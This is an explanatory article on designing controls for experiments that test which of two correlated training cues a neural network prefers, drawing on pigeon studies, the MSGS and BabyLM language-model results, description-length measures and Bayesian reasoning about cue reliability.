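# Controls and confounds in experiments that test which of two correlated cues a neural network prefers

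## What an ambiguous-cue experiment claims and what else could explain its result

An ambiguous-cue experiment tests which of two cues a neural network relies on when either one would be enough. A neural network is a program that learns a task from labelled examples by adjusting a large set of numbers (its weights) until its outputs match the labels. A cue is any property of the input that predicts the label, such as the colour of an object or the presence of a word. The experimenter first trains the network on an ambiguous training set, in which the two cues always agree, so either one alone predicts the label equally well. The experimenter then tests the network on a conflict set, in which the two cues point to different labels. If the network's answers follow one cue, researchers usually conclude that it prefers that cue.

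It matters which cue a network prefers because cues that coincide in training data often don't coincide in later data. A network that recognises an animal by its usual background does well until the animal appears somewhere else. But several things other than a preference can produce the same test answers. A tendency to follow one cue on the conflict set therefore counts as a "preference" here only if it remains after the experimenter has ruled out the other explanations.

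### The red squares and the blue circles

Suppose the training pictures are red squares labelled 1 and blue circles labelled 0. Training covers two of the four combinations of colour and shape.

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | In training, label 1 | Not in training. Colour points to 1, shape to 0 |
| Blue | Not in training. Colour points to 0, shape to 1 | In training, label 0 |

The conflict set contains 1,000 red circles and 1,000 blue squares. A third set, the agreement set, contains red squares and blue circles that the experimenter kept out of training. It tests whether the network can still do the task at all.

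Nothing in the training pictures settles what the network should answer on the conflict set. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and the experimenter computes that loss only on red squares and blue circles. Two networks that give the same outputs on those pictures have the same loss, whatever they do with a red circle. Adding another million red squares would not help. If one considers only yes-or-no rules that use colour and shape, exactly four fit the training data without error:

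| Rule for answering 1 | Red circle | Blue square | Answers that match colour, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is red | 1 | 0 | 2,000 |
| It is square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is red and square | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| It is red or square | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Which of these rules a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning anything about the learner, apart from the data, that leads it to one rule over another that fits equally well. The network's design, starting weights and training procedure can all contribute. Data never fully determine how a learner will treat cases it has not seen, a point that Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, trace to a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Because the biases of modern networks are hard to work out from their design, Dasgupta and colleagues propose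 inferring them from behaviour, as psychologists do with people.

There is good evidence that networks do not learn two redundant cues equally well. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of objects with controlled shapes, colours and textures, and made two of the three properties match perfectly. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then tested how well a simple linear classifier could recover each property from the network's internal activity. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly recoverable from AlexNet and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was easier to recover. Untrained networks showed the same ranking of colour, then shape, then texture. This measures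 what the network represents, which is not quite the same as what its answers depend on, but it suggests that unequal learning is normal.

### From "it followed colour" to "it prefers colour"

Say that the trained network answers 1 for 950 of the red circles and 0 for 940 of the blue squares. It has followed colour on 1,890 of 2,000 conflict pictures, or 94.5%. The argument from that figure to a preference needs more than the figure:

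1. On the conflict set, the answers matched colour far more often than shape.
2. The network could have learned to use shape, had shape been the only guide.
3. Colour and shape were equally reliable in training, and neither was easier to pick up for some incidental reason.
4. The answers depended on the content of each picture and were not a habitual response to anything unfamiliar.
5. The network used colour itself, and not some other property or particular object that happened to accompany it.
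6. Another run of the same training would have come out in much the same way.
7. Therefore the network prefers colour to shape.

The conflict set directly establishes the first premise. In this example it also supports the fourth, because a network that gave the same answer to every unfamiliar picture would match colour on only 1,000 of the 2,000. A conflict set of only red circles would not provide this support. Any of the other four premises could be false without changing the 94.5% result.

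The second premise fails if the network could not have learned to use shape. For example, the experimenter may have shrunk the pictures until squares and circles looked nearly the same. The network could still score perfectly on the agreement set, because colour alone is enough to get every red square and blue circle right. A single-cue control, a separate training run in which only shape predicts the label, would reveal the problem.

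A network that can learn shape may still follow colour because shape was less predictive or less available in training. Predictivity is how often a cue agrees with the label in the training data. If a drawing error turned one red square in twenty into a red circle, shape would predict the label less well than colour, and following colour would be sensible. Availability is how easily a network picks up a cue for reasons other than predictivity, such as size or contrast. For example, a bright red fill may cover half the picture while the shape shows only along a thin edge. To check for both problems, experimenters can count how often each cue matches the label in the actual training files, then repeat the experiment with the two cues made comparably easy to see.

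The result could also come from a default answer, the label a network tends to give when neither cue determines its output. This is often the more common label in training. A network that answers 1 to every unfamiliar picture will appear to follow colour on all the red circles and shape on all the blue squares, so reporting these two halves of the conflict set separately reveals the default.

Particular words or objects can also reveal the label. This is a risk especially in experiments with text, where the intended cue may be abstract, such as verb tense. If a few verbs account for most of the past-tense training sentences, a network can memorise those verbs without learning tense. This problem is called lexical leakage. Testing the network on words that never occurred in training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

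A third cue is a property that the experimenter did not intend to vary but that also predicts the label or affects the test answers. Suppose the red ink is brighter than the blue. Brightness then varies with colour in all four kinds of picture, and a network that responds only to brightness will produce the same 94.5% as one that responds to hue. To detect a third cue like this, the experimenter changes the brightness while keeping hue and shape fixed, and checks whether the answers change.

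Last, the result may be due to the particular random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds can learn different rules even though both reach a perfect score in training. Repeating the training with many seeds and reporting the spread of results shows whether the outcome is typical of the training method or particular to one run.

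It is open to dispute whether a cue's availability, or how easy it is to learn, is a rival explanation for a network's preference. Dasgupta and colleagues define "feature-level bias" by which feature is easier for a system to learn. On that definition, a network that follows colour because colour is easy has a colour bias, and there is no rival explanation to rule out. Hermann and Lampinen's results fit this view fairly well, since the property their networks came to prefer was the one most recoverable before training. Whether ease is a rival explanation seems to depend on how broad the claim is. The reason colour was easy does not affect a prediction about more pictures drawn in the same way, but it matters for a claim about colour and shape in general, because a paler red or a thicker outline might reverse the result.

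### Reynolds's pigeons

Psychologists used redundant cues long before anyone tried them on neural networks. The classic case is George Reynolds's "Attention in the Pigeon" (1961). *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes the procedure. Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a key. Pecking brought food at irregular intervals when the key showed a white triangle on a red background, and nothing when it showed a white circle on a green background. Triangle and red both signalled food, so a bird could succeed by using either.

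After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the food and showed the four elements one at a time, with each white figure on a black background and each colour without a figure. One bird pecked more at the triangle and the other more at plain red, and both pecked little at the circle or at green. Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus, using "attend" to mean only that the aspect controlled the bird's responses.

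Reynolds showed the birds each element alone, whereas a conflict test would have set red against the triangle, for example by showing a white circle on red. In the running example, his test would amount to showing the network a plain red patch and then a colourless square. A weak response to an element shown alone could mean that the animal had learned nothing about it, or only that the element looked too unlike the training display to trigger the response.

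Later work gave reason to take the second possibility seriously. In Vila and Monroy's account, the few direct replications disagreed with the original. Farthing and Hearst found in 1970 that colour tended to gain more control than form. In 1976, Wilkie and Masson trained pigeons with the combined stimulus, then compared how quickly the birds learned a discrimination with each element separately, and found that both elements could control pecking. Kendall and Mills in 1979 came closest to a conflict test. Their pigeons pecked more at the colour than at the form, but pecked less at the rewarded colour when the unrewarded form was laid over it, so they had evidently learned something about form as well. An animal's failure to respond to a cue in one kind of test is weak evidence that it never learned the cue, and the same caution applies to a network.

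Two further features of the pigeon work also cause problems in experiments with networks. First, Reynolds's birds had the same training but ended up relying on different cues, and as Vila and Monroy point out, nothing in the experiment explains why. If Reynolds had tested only one bird, the result would have looked clear but been misleading. Second, the winning cue can change easily. Vila and Monroy had four students search for a hidden exit in a virtual Maya temple, where both the angle of a corner and a coloured symbol beside it marked the exit. When tested on each cue separately, all four relied more on the symbol. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the colour of the symbols, and the angle gained the stronger control.

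Lea, Pothos and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple feature use in pigeons' category discrimination*, place Reynolds's study in a group of experiments in which every cue predicts reward perfectly. In both old and recent studies of this kind, some birds come under the control of only one cue. Lea and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to unequal salience, meaning that differences along some dimensions stand out more than others. They trained pigeons on striped discs that varied in hue, stripe angle and stripe spacing, and adjusted the differences until the birds learned about all three at roughly the same rate. All three cues then controlled the birds' pecking, and none dominated consistently across birds. This only partly supports salience as the cause, because the early training presented the cues separately, which forced the birds to learn each one.

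### Separating a cue conflict from its neighbours

Dasgupta and colleagues applied the psychological approach to machine learning and added training conditions that help interpret the conflict result. They call the cue that defines the correct label the discriminant and the other cue the distractor. If colour is the discriminant in the running example, every condition ends with the same test on red circles, and only the training pictures differ. The last column gives results from their experiment on film reviews, in which the discriminant was whether a review was positive or negative and the distractor was whether it contained the word "film".

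| Condition | Training pictures, in the running example | Accuracy on the held-out film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red squares (1), blue circles (0) | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | Red squares (1), blue squares (0) | 84% |
| Partial exposure | Red squares (1), blue squares (0), blue circles (0) | 30.1% |

The cue-conflict condition is the actual ambiguous-cue experiment. Accuracy here means agreement with the discriminant, sentiment, so 19.7% means that the network followed the presence of "film" about four times in five. That result alone could mean that the network, a small LSTM, was unable to learn sentiment. The zero-shot condition makes this very unlikely, because "film" never appeared in its training data and sentiment was the only guide, yet the network correctly classified 84% of reviews containing the word.

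Partial exposure tests whether a network still uses shape when colour alone is enough to predict the label. With blue squares added and the data balanced as the researchers did it, shape would be right for three quarters of the training pictures, while colour is right for all of them. A learner that looks for the smallest sufficient rule would now drop shape and call a red circle a 1. A learner that goes by overall resemblance to past examples would still find the red circle ambiguous, because it shares its colour with the red squares and its shape with the blue circles. Dasgupta and colleagues call this second tendency exemplar bias and measure it by the drop in accuracy from zero shot to partial exposure, here 54 percentage points. So a network's answers on a conflict set may reflect which cue is easier for it, and may also reflect a tendency to use every available cue. The cue-conflict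 condition alone measures only the first of these.

To guard against confounds, the researchers kept the two labels equally common and the amount of training data constant across conditions. They chose a word that occurs in about half of all reviews and no more often in positive than in negative ones, and they discarded networks that scored below 80% on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. They also ran a version in which the inputs were points on a plane and the two cues were its two coordinates, identical by construction. Networks had no reason to prefer either cue, and the cue-conflict result averaged over 20 runs was exactly at chance. On photographs of faces, the outcome depended on the pair of attributes. Networks learned "male" more easily than "high cheekbones" but showed almost no bias between "mouth open" and "wearing lipstick", and network size made little difference.

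The test is weak because it uses only one of the two conflict cells. If the conflict set contained red circles but no blue squares, a network that answered 1 to everything unfamiliar would appear to follow colour perfectly, and one that always answered 0 would appear to follow shape perfectly. Balanced labels remove the most common cause of such a default. The 84% in the zero-shot condition, on the same held-out cell, is also reassuring, though it comes from a network with different training. Testing the cue-conflict network on the other cell as well would show directly whether it has such a default.

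## Checking that each cue can be learned alone

The experimenter runs a single-cue control, in which only shape predicts the label, to find out whether a network that followed colour could have learned shape. The control starts from the same network as the ambiguous run, whether untrained or pretrained.

In principle each cue needs its own control, but the control for the losing cue matters more. A network that follows colour on nearly every conflict picture must have learned colour, but that result doesn't show whether it could have learned shape. If the conflict score is close to the middle, the experimenter needs both controls, because the network may have learned neither cue well.

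### Removing the other cue or making it random

To stop colour from predicting the label, the experimenter can take it out of the pictures or scramble it.

| Shape control | Training pictures | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour absent | Grey squares (1), grey circles (0) | The network can detect shape in pictures like these |
| Colour random | Squares (1) and circles (0), half of each red and half blue | The network can detect shape and use it while colour varies |

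A network that fails to learn shape even when colour is absent almost certainly could not have used shape in the ambiguous run. Success is weaker evidence about performance on the conflict set, because the network has seen no red or blue pictures in training and may do badly on red circles only because red is new. Training only on red pictures would make the network familiar with red circles but not with blue squares.

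When colour is random, all four combinations of shape and colour occur in training, so the conflict set contains no new combinations. But unlike the ambiguous run, this version also includes training pictures on which colour gives the wrong answer, so its score is an upper limit on how well the network could have used shape in the ambiguous run. If a network passes when colour is absent but fails when colour is random, it can detect shape but has not learned to disregard colour.

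The control should otherwise match the ambiguous run, with the same architecture, number of examples and number of training steps. If the ambiguous run used 10,000 pictures, a control with 100,000 might reach 99% on shape when one with 10,000 would have stayed near chance. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the network could have learned shape in the ambiguous run. A control with too few pictures can lead to the opposite error, making shape seem unlearnable when the network could have learned it.

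The test pictures should be new, and should preferably differ from the training pictures in more than small details, because a large network can memorise a lot. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that classifiers can score perfectly even on tasks with random labels if the training and test data come from the same source.

### The ceiling for a full preference

The experimenter should also run the shape-only network on the conflict set. If it matches shape on 80% of the red circles and blue squares, a network with a complete preference for shape could be expected to do about the same. The ceiling is therefore about 80%, and a score of 75% in the ambiguous run would be close to a full preference.

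The correction can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the colour-only network matches colour on 99% of the conflict set, the shape-only network matches shape on 80%, and the network from the ambiguous run matches shape on 45%. Measured against 50%, the last score suggests a slight lean towards colour. But full reliance on colour would give a shape score of 1%, and full reliance on shape would give 80%. If the network uses shape on a fraction *p* of the pictures and colour on the rest, then 0.80*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.45, so *p* is about 0.56 and the network leans towards shape. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the network uses one cue at a time and makes the same errors as the controls, but it is better than treating 50% as neutral.

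In Dasgupta and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the zero-shot condition was in effect a control that tested sentiment without the word "film", so the 84% score in that condition is the ceiling for their cue-conflict score.

### The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a study of language models by Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, made early and unusually thorough use of single-cue controls. Researchers pretrain a language model by having it predict missing or upcoming words in large amounts of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much pretraining a model needs before it prefers grammatical cues to superficial ones. They used four linguistic and five surface cues to build a collection of English sentence tasks called the Mixed Signals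 Generalization Set (MSGS).

| Cue | Type | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular past verb | Linguistic | The cats slept | The cats meow |
| Adjective | Linguistic | Lincoln was tall | Lincoln was president |
| "Control" construction | Linguistic | Sue is eager to sleep | Sue is likely to sleep |
| Main verb in "-ing" | Linguistic | Cats who eat mice are purring | Cats who are eating mice purr |
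| First word is "the" | Surface | The cat ran | A cat ran |
| Length | Surface | The cat chased a mouse | The cat ran |
| Contains "the" | Surface | That cat saw the mouse | That cat saw a mouse |
| "The" comes before "a" | Surface | The cat saw a mouse | A cat saw the mouse |
| Title case | Surface | The Cat Ran | The cat ran |

"Control" in the third row is a grammatical term, unrelated to experimental controls. The two sentences look alike but differ in structure, because "eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes the whole situation of her sleeping.

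Pairing each linguistic cue with each surface cue gives 20 ambiguous tasks. For the pair of adjective and "the", the training data would contain sentences such as "The old horse slept" (labelled 1) and "A horse slept" (labelled 0), and the conflict set would contain "An old horse slept" and "The horse slept". There are also nine control tasks, one per cue, in which that cue alone determines the label. The researchers used the same fine-tuning settings throughout, with five passes through the data and no early stopping. They tested on sentences from new templates, which in some tasks also contained new key words.

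They score each ambiguous run with a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the network's answers and the labels that the linguistic cue gives on the conflict set:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of 1s and 0s that match the linguistic cue, and FP and FN are the numbers of 1s and 0s that don't. Because the surface cue always gives the opposite label here, a network scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic cue and −1 if it always follows the surface cue. In the running example, where colour takes the place of the linguistic cue, a network that correctly labels 950 of 1,000 red circles and 940 of 1,000 blue squares scores 0.89.

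Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They pretrained 12 themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on nine control tasks and 20 ambiguous tasks. Each ambiguous task had four versions, with 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data replaced by conflict examples that carried the linguistic label, a procedure they call inoculation. With three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights), this makes 13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 fine-tuning runs. The controls account for 351 of them, about a tenth, so they added little computation.

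Most models did nearly perfectly on most controls, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the controls for the adjective and the "eager to sleep" construction. So when a model scored below 0.7 on a cue's control at a given learning rate, the researchers dropped its results at that learning rate for every task involving the cue, or plotted them as grey points. They had already discarded a tenth candidate cue, whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms (such as "little" and "big"), because only RoBERTa-base could learn it alone.

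After filtering, only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic cue with any regularity when the training data were fully ambiguous, and even it often followed the surface cue. The other models mostly followed the surface cue, although they had passed the controls. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic cue between 0.1% and 0.3% inoculation, and those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word models never fully switched. The results also depended heavily on the surface cue. Most models followed the linguistic cue over sentence length even without inoculation, but it was very hard to shift models away from title case.

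Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise linguistic cues with fairly little pretraining but come to prefer them only with far more. The study could not have supported this conclusion without the filter. A model that cannot recognise adjectives will follow "the" whenever the two cues coincide, and will score near −1. The smallest models could not learn two of the four linguistic cues, and those two appear in half of the 20 tasks. The rise in scores from 1 million to 100 million words would have looked entirely like a change in preference, though part of it would have come from models learning what an adjective is. The antonym task would have had the same effect on a larger scale, because every model except RoBERTa-base would have appeared to prefer the surface cue.

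The inoculation runs are a second check on whether a model can use the linguistic cue. If 100 conflict examples among 10,000 are enough to make a model follow that cue, the model was evidently able to use it with the surface cue present. The results for the 1-million-word models are less clear. On the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, they eventually stopped following title case but never started using the verb cue. That looks more like difficulty in using the verb cue than a preference against it, even though small models did well on that cue in the control.

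### The same scores without the filter

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, used a reduced version of MSGS with six ambiguous tasks and five controls. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describe the scores on the ambiguous tasks as largely negative and take this to mean that models of this size tend to prefer surface cues. Their table gives a score for every listed model on every ambiguous task, whether or not it passed the controls.

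Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, describe ELC-BERT, the model that won two tracks of the competition. They report control scores beside the bias scores for ELC-BERT and several other models, so readers can apply the filter afterwards. All scores in this table are Matthews correlations, averaged over several runs.

| Model and pretraining | Cues | Linguistic control | Surface control | Bias score | Reading with the controls |
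|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 10 million words | Main verb in "-ing" / contains "the" | 0.28 | 1.00 | −1.00 | Could barely use the verb cue |
| OPT, 100 million words | Adjective / contains "the" | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | Had learned neither cue well |
| LTG-BERT, 100 million words | Main verb in "-ing" / "the" before "a" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Had only half learned the surface cue |
| ELC-BERT, 100 million words | "Eager to sleep" construction / contains "the" | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.64 | Preferred the surface cue |

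Only the last row supports a claim about preference. T5's −1.00 is not evidence that it prefers "the", because its linguistic control is 0.28. Without that control, the score would look like the strongest possible evidence of such a preference. OPT's 0.11 could be read as an even balance between the two cues, and LTG-BERT's 0.20 as a slight preference for the grammatical cue.

OPT scored 0.14 on the control for "the" and 1.00 on the control for the main verb, yet its bias score was −0.55, well towards the surface side, when the two cues competed. This is puzzling, because a network that cannot learn "the" should not be able to follow it. Perhaps the sentences in the ambiguous task made the cue easier to detect than those in the control did, or had some unintended property that guided the answers. MSGS has one control per cue, but the exact form of a cue sometimes depends on the cue it is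 paired with. The length threshold, for example, differs from one linguistic cue to the next. A separate control for each pair would be safer.

The general finding for BabyLM still holds after filtering. T5's average on the smaller corpus moves only from −0.68 to −0.70, though it now covers two tasks instead of six. OPT's average on that corpus moves from −0.64 to about −0.9 because the filter removes tasks in which OPT had failed to learn "the". Models of this size do seem to favour surface cues, but the individual scores are much less trustworthy than the overall direction.

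Averaging the controls together with the bias scores is a worse mistake than leaving them out. In the BabyLM organisers' summary table, Llama 2, a far larger model included for comparison, scores 0.26 on MSGS, but its average over the six ambiguous tasks is −0.24. The summary figure is a mean over all subtasks, apparently including the five controls. A model that learned every cue perfectly in isolation and always preferred the surface cue would score (5 × 1 + 6 × −1) / 11, or −0.09, which looks like no preference. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, avoids this by averaging only the six ambiguous tasks, over 15 runs each. Samuel's model, BootBERT, scores −0.68 by that calculation and 0.28 in the organisers' summary table.

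### Two learnable cues can still be unequally hard

Passing a single-cue control shows that the network could reach a certain score by the end of training, but not how quickly. If one cue takes 50 examples to learn and the other takes 50,000, the network will pass both controls when each uses 100,000 examples to match the ambiguous run.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this difference with description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the input sentences. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at one bit each. The sender and receiver then both train the same network on that block and use its predictions to compress the next, larger block, and so on until the receiver has all the labels. Each compressed label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the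 network gave that label. That is 0.01 bits at 99%, 1 bit at 50%, when the network is guessing, and 6.6 bits at 1%. If the network learns the cue early, nearly all the labels take few bits to send, so an easy cue has a short description length.

They first tried this on artificial data, training a small LSTM on sequences of ten numbers. The surface cue, which they call the spurious feature, was always the presence of the number 2. The target cue, which determined the label, varied between experiments. Its description length was 0.29 thousand bits when it was the presence of the number 1, and 397.64 thousand bits when it was whether the first number equals the last. Both are totals for 200,000 labels, so guessing would have taken 200 thousand bits. The second figure is nearly twice that because the networks overfitted the small early blocks and made confident errors on the later ones. It is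 safer to use such values to rank cues than to say that one is 1,400 times as hard as the other.

The ranking predicted behaviour well. With the easy target, the network stopped relying on the number 2 once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without the target. With the hard target, it kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the surface cue.

Experiments with English sentences give a reason not to rely on a pass. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of target and surface cues from three points of grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. Two pretrained models, BERT and T5, learned all 20 targets in isolation with over 99% accuracy, so they would have passed any reasonable filter. But the number of counterexamples they needed before they used the target varied greatly from pair to pair. The easier the target was relative to the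 surface cue, the fewer they needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). For some pairs with an easy target, T5 needed none. An older kind of model, an LSTM with fixed GloVe word vectors, learned only 11 of the 20 targets alone, which made its results hard to interpret.

These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that ease of learning causes the choice. Reporting the description lengths, or at least the learning curves from the two controls, shows the reader how much easier one cue was to learn than the other, whether or not one counts ease as part of the preference.

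A control for the target cue ideally includes examples that have the target but lack the surface cue, and these are often hard to write in natural language. For example, "ever" is acceptable in "No girl ever played" but not in "A girl ever played". If the target is whether "ever" is acceptable and the surface cue is the presence of "no" or "not", the experimenter needs sentences in which "ever" is acceptable without either word. English has some ("Few girls ever played"), but they introduce new words and constructions, which add new cues.

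Lovering and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the surface cue present in every example and varying only the target. They could measure difficulty both ways on the artificial data, and the two methods ranked the four targets in the same order. The measurements were close for the easiest target (0.29 and 0.34 thousand bits) but further apart for the hardest (397.64 and 607.46 thousand bits).

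This workaround corresponds to making every picture red in the shape control and, like that control, it does not test the target without its usual companion, which can matter. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the study with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the target cue was present and negatively when it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the surface cue was the word "review". Prompts with the target alone appeared only in testing. As the researchers added counterexamples to training, the models learned to ignore the surface cue when it appeared alone, but on most tasks they still did not respond reliably to the target alone.

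Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that earned little reward on prompts with neither cue. This is a sensible check that training worked, but it cannot replace a single-cue control, because a model can do well on those prompts without having learned the target. In their hardest task, where the target was a count of spaces, heavy counterevidence sharply reduced the reward even on prompts with both cues. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative reviews whatever the prompt.

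### Choosing a threshold and handling a failure

The 0.7 threshold is arbitrary. With equally common labels and evenly divided errors, it corresponds to 85% accuracy, so a network that barely passes the linguistic control and then shows a complete linguistic preference would have a bias score of about 0.7. A complete surface preference would score −1 if the network's performance on the surface control is perfect. A low threshold therefore skews the score towards whichever cue the network learned better. A very high threshold removes this skew, but it discards many runs and limits the conclusions to easy cues.

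A fixed cut-off also treats similar results differently. In Charpentier and Samuel's results, ELC-BERT scored 0.76 on the adjective control and LTG-BERT 0.65, each with a spread of 0.07 or 0.08 over several runs. The filter would keep ELC-BERT's adjective results and drop LTG-BERT's. The experimenter should choose the cut-off before looking at the conflict set, then report whether a stricter or looser one changes the conclusion. Reporting each conflict score next to its ceiling is even more informative, because readers can then judge borderline cases themselves.

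Filtering can make comparisons between models unfair. A weak model fails the hard controls, so its average covers only the easy cues, while a strong model's average covers all of them. In MSGS, the remaining results for the smallest models come mostly from irregular verbs and "-ing" forms. A fair comparison between sizes would use only the tasks whose controls every model passed.

When a control fails, the experimenter should first find out which examples the network gets wrong. If it does well on new examples of the familiar kind but badly on examples from new templates, it has learned something narrower than the intended cue. If it does badly on both, the experimenter can try another learning rate, more examples or longer training, and must then make the same change to the ambiguous run. The experimenter can also make the cue easier to see, for instance by drawing larger shapes, but any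 conclusion then applies only to large shapes. If nothing helps, the pair is unsuitable for testing a preference in that network. The conflict result can still help predict what the network will do, because a network that cannot learn shape will follow colour. The experimenter should mark this result as a failed control, like the grey points in the MSGS figures, and leave it out of any average preference.

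### Two questions at once

A more recent experiment shows how the check would work with language models. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, gave models prompts with two multiple-choice questions on different topics, such as sport, sentiment or grammar. The model had to learn to answer one question and ignore the other. The correct choices for the two questions were always the same in training and always different in the test set. In a second kind of task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, and in training the correct pronoun always matched the gender stereotype of a profession.

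After ordinary fine-tuning, the models followed the wrong cue in the pronoun task and in most of the two-question tasks, with accuracy near 0% in some cases. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning while removing the directions they had identified with the unwanted concept from the models' internal activity. Accuracy on the reversed test set rose, in some cases to nearly 100%.

Their summary of the work reports no single-cue control, though one would be easy to run. The experimenter could train the model on prompts that contain only the intended question, or on prompts that contain both questions but where the right choice for the unwanted one matches the label only at chance. An accuracy near 0% shows that the model can answer the unwanted question, but not whether it could have learned to answer the intended one.

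For many of the pairs, the intervention itself partly fills this gap. If a model reaches nearly 100% once the intervention removes the concepts behind the unwanted question, it could learn the intended question from the same training data. As far as ability is concerned, the original result then looks like a real preference between two learnable cues. This reasoning doesn't apply where the intervention failed, as it did for a pair that set a question on subject-verb agreement against one on pronouns. kh4dien and colleagues attribute that failure to the difficulty of separating two related grammatical concepts inside the model. They may well be right, but the model might also have had trouble learning the intended question in this format. Training on that question alone would settle which explanation is correct.

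## Matching how reliable and how noticeable the two cues are

A network that passes both single-cue controls may still follow colour because the two cues differed in predictivity or availability. People call both of these problems "noise", and wrong labels too, but the three affect a conflict test differently.

### Three things called noise

One of three things could go wrong with a training set of 10,000 pictures, half of them red squares labelled 1 and half blue circles labelled 0.

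| Fault | Colour matches the label | Shape matches the label | Conflict pictures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 labels are wrong, at random | 95% | 95% | None |
| 500 pictures have the wrong shape | 100% | 95% | 500 |
| All the outlines are very faint | 100% | 100% | None |

Wrong labels (label noise) make both cues less reliable by the same amount. The training set stays ambiguous because every picture is still a red square or a blue circle, so a network that uses colour and one that uses shape give the same answers and make the same 500 mistakes. The experimenter only needs to check that the errors fall evenly on 1s and 0s, because an imbalance could create a default answer.

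Drawing some pictures with the wrong shape (cue noise) breaks the ambiguity, because the training set now contains 500 red circles and blue squares, all labelled by colour. This accidentally repeats the inoculation procedure of Warstadt and colleagues. Some of their models switched cues when such examples made up far less than 5% of the training data, so a drawing error in even one picture out of 500 could determine which cue wins when the network has only a weak preference between them.

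Faint outlines are harder to classify, but shape still matches every label in the training files, so the files remain ambiguous between the two cues. If the network can read the outlines but takes longer to learn them, only availability has changed. But if the outlines are so faint that it misreads one shape in ten, the shape it detects matches the label only 90% of the time, and the effect is much like cue noise. The extreme case is an object that vanishes when the software shrinks the picture. The shape-only control will reveal this problem because the network's score on new pictures will level off near 90%. Counting matches in the files will not reveal it.

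### What an ideal learner would do with unequal cues

Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 99% of training pictures and shape in 90%. Suppose also that the two labels are equally common and that, for pictures with a given label, the errors in colour and shape are independent. An ideal learner, meaning one that knows these figures and applies Bayes' rule, would reason about a red circle like this:

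- If the label is 1, the chance of red is 0.99 and the chance of a circle is 0.10, so the chance of a red circle is 0.099.
- If the label is 0, the chance of red is 0.01 and the chance of a circle is 0.90, so the chance of a red circle is 0.009.

The odds in favour of label 1, which colour predicts, are 0.099 / 0.009, or 11 to 1, which is a probability of 11/12, about 0.92. The calculation for a blue square is the same with the labels exchanged.

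It is often easier to give each cue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Colour's weight is ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 and shape's is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The learner adds the weights when the cues agree and subtracts them when they conflict. The difference here is 2.40, so the odds in favour of colour are e^2.40, again about 11 to 1.

A learner that always gives the likelier answer would match colour on all 2,000 pictures in the conflict set. One that chooses answers in proportion to their probability would match colour on about 1,830. Neither learner is biased towards colour, so a network trained on these data could follow colour without being biased towards it.

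The result hardly depends on the assumption of independence. Colour's success rate is 9 percentage points higher than shape's, so pictures where only colour is right outnumber those where only shape is right by 9% of the training set. Colour is wrong on just 1% of pictures, so shape can be the only correct cue on at most 1%. Colour is therefore right on at least 10 of every 11 conflict pictures in training (91%), and on all of them if shape fails whenever colour fails.

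Small mismatches in reliability matter most when both cues are highly reliable, as they are in most ambiguous training sets. If colour is 91% reliable, the other cue is 90% reliable and their errors are independent, colour's label is correct on only 53% of conflict pictures, and a network might easily miss the difference. If the reliabilities are 99.9% and 99%, colour's label is correct on 91% of them. Adding label noise does not remove the imbalance. With cues that are 99% and 90% reliable, colour's label would still be correct on 87.5% of conflict pictures after 5% of the labels were flipped.

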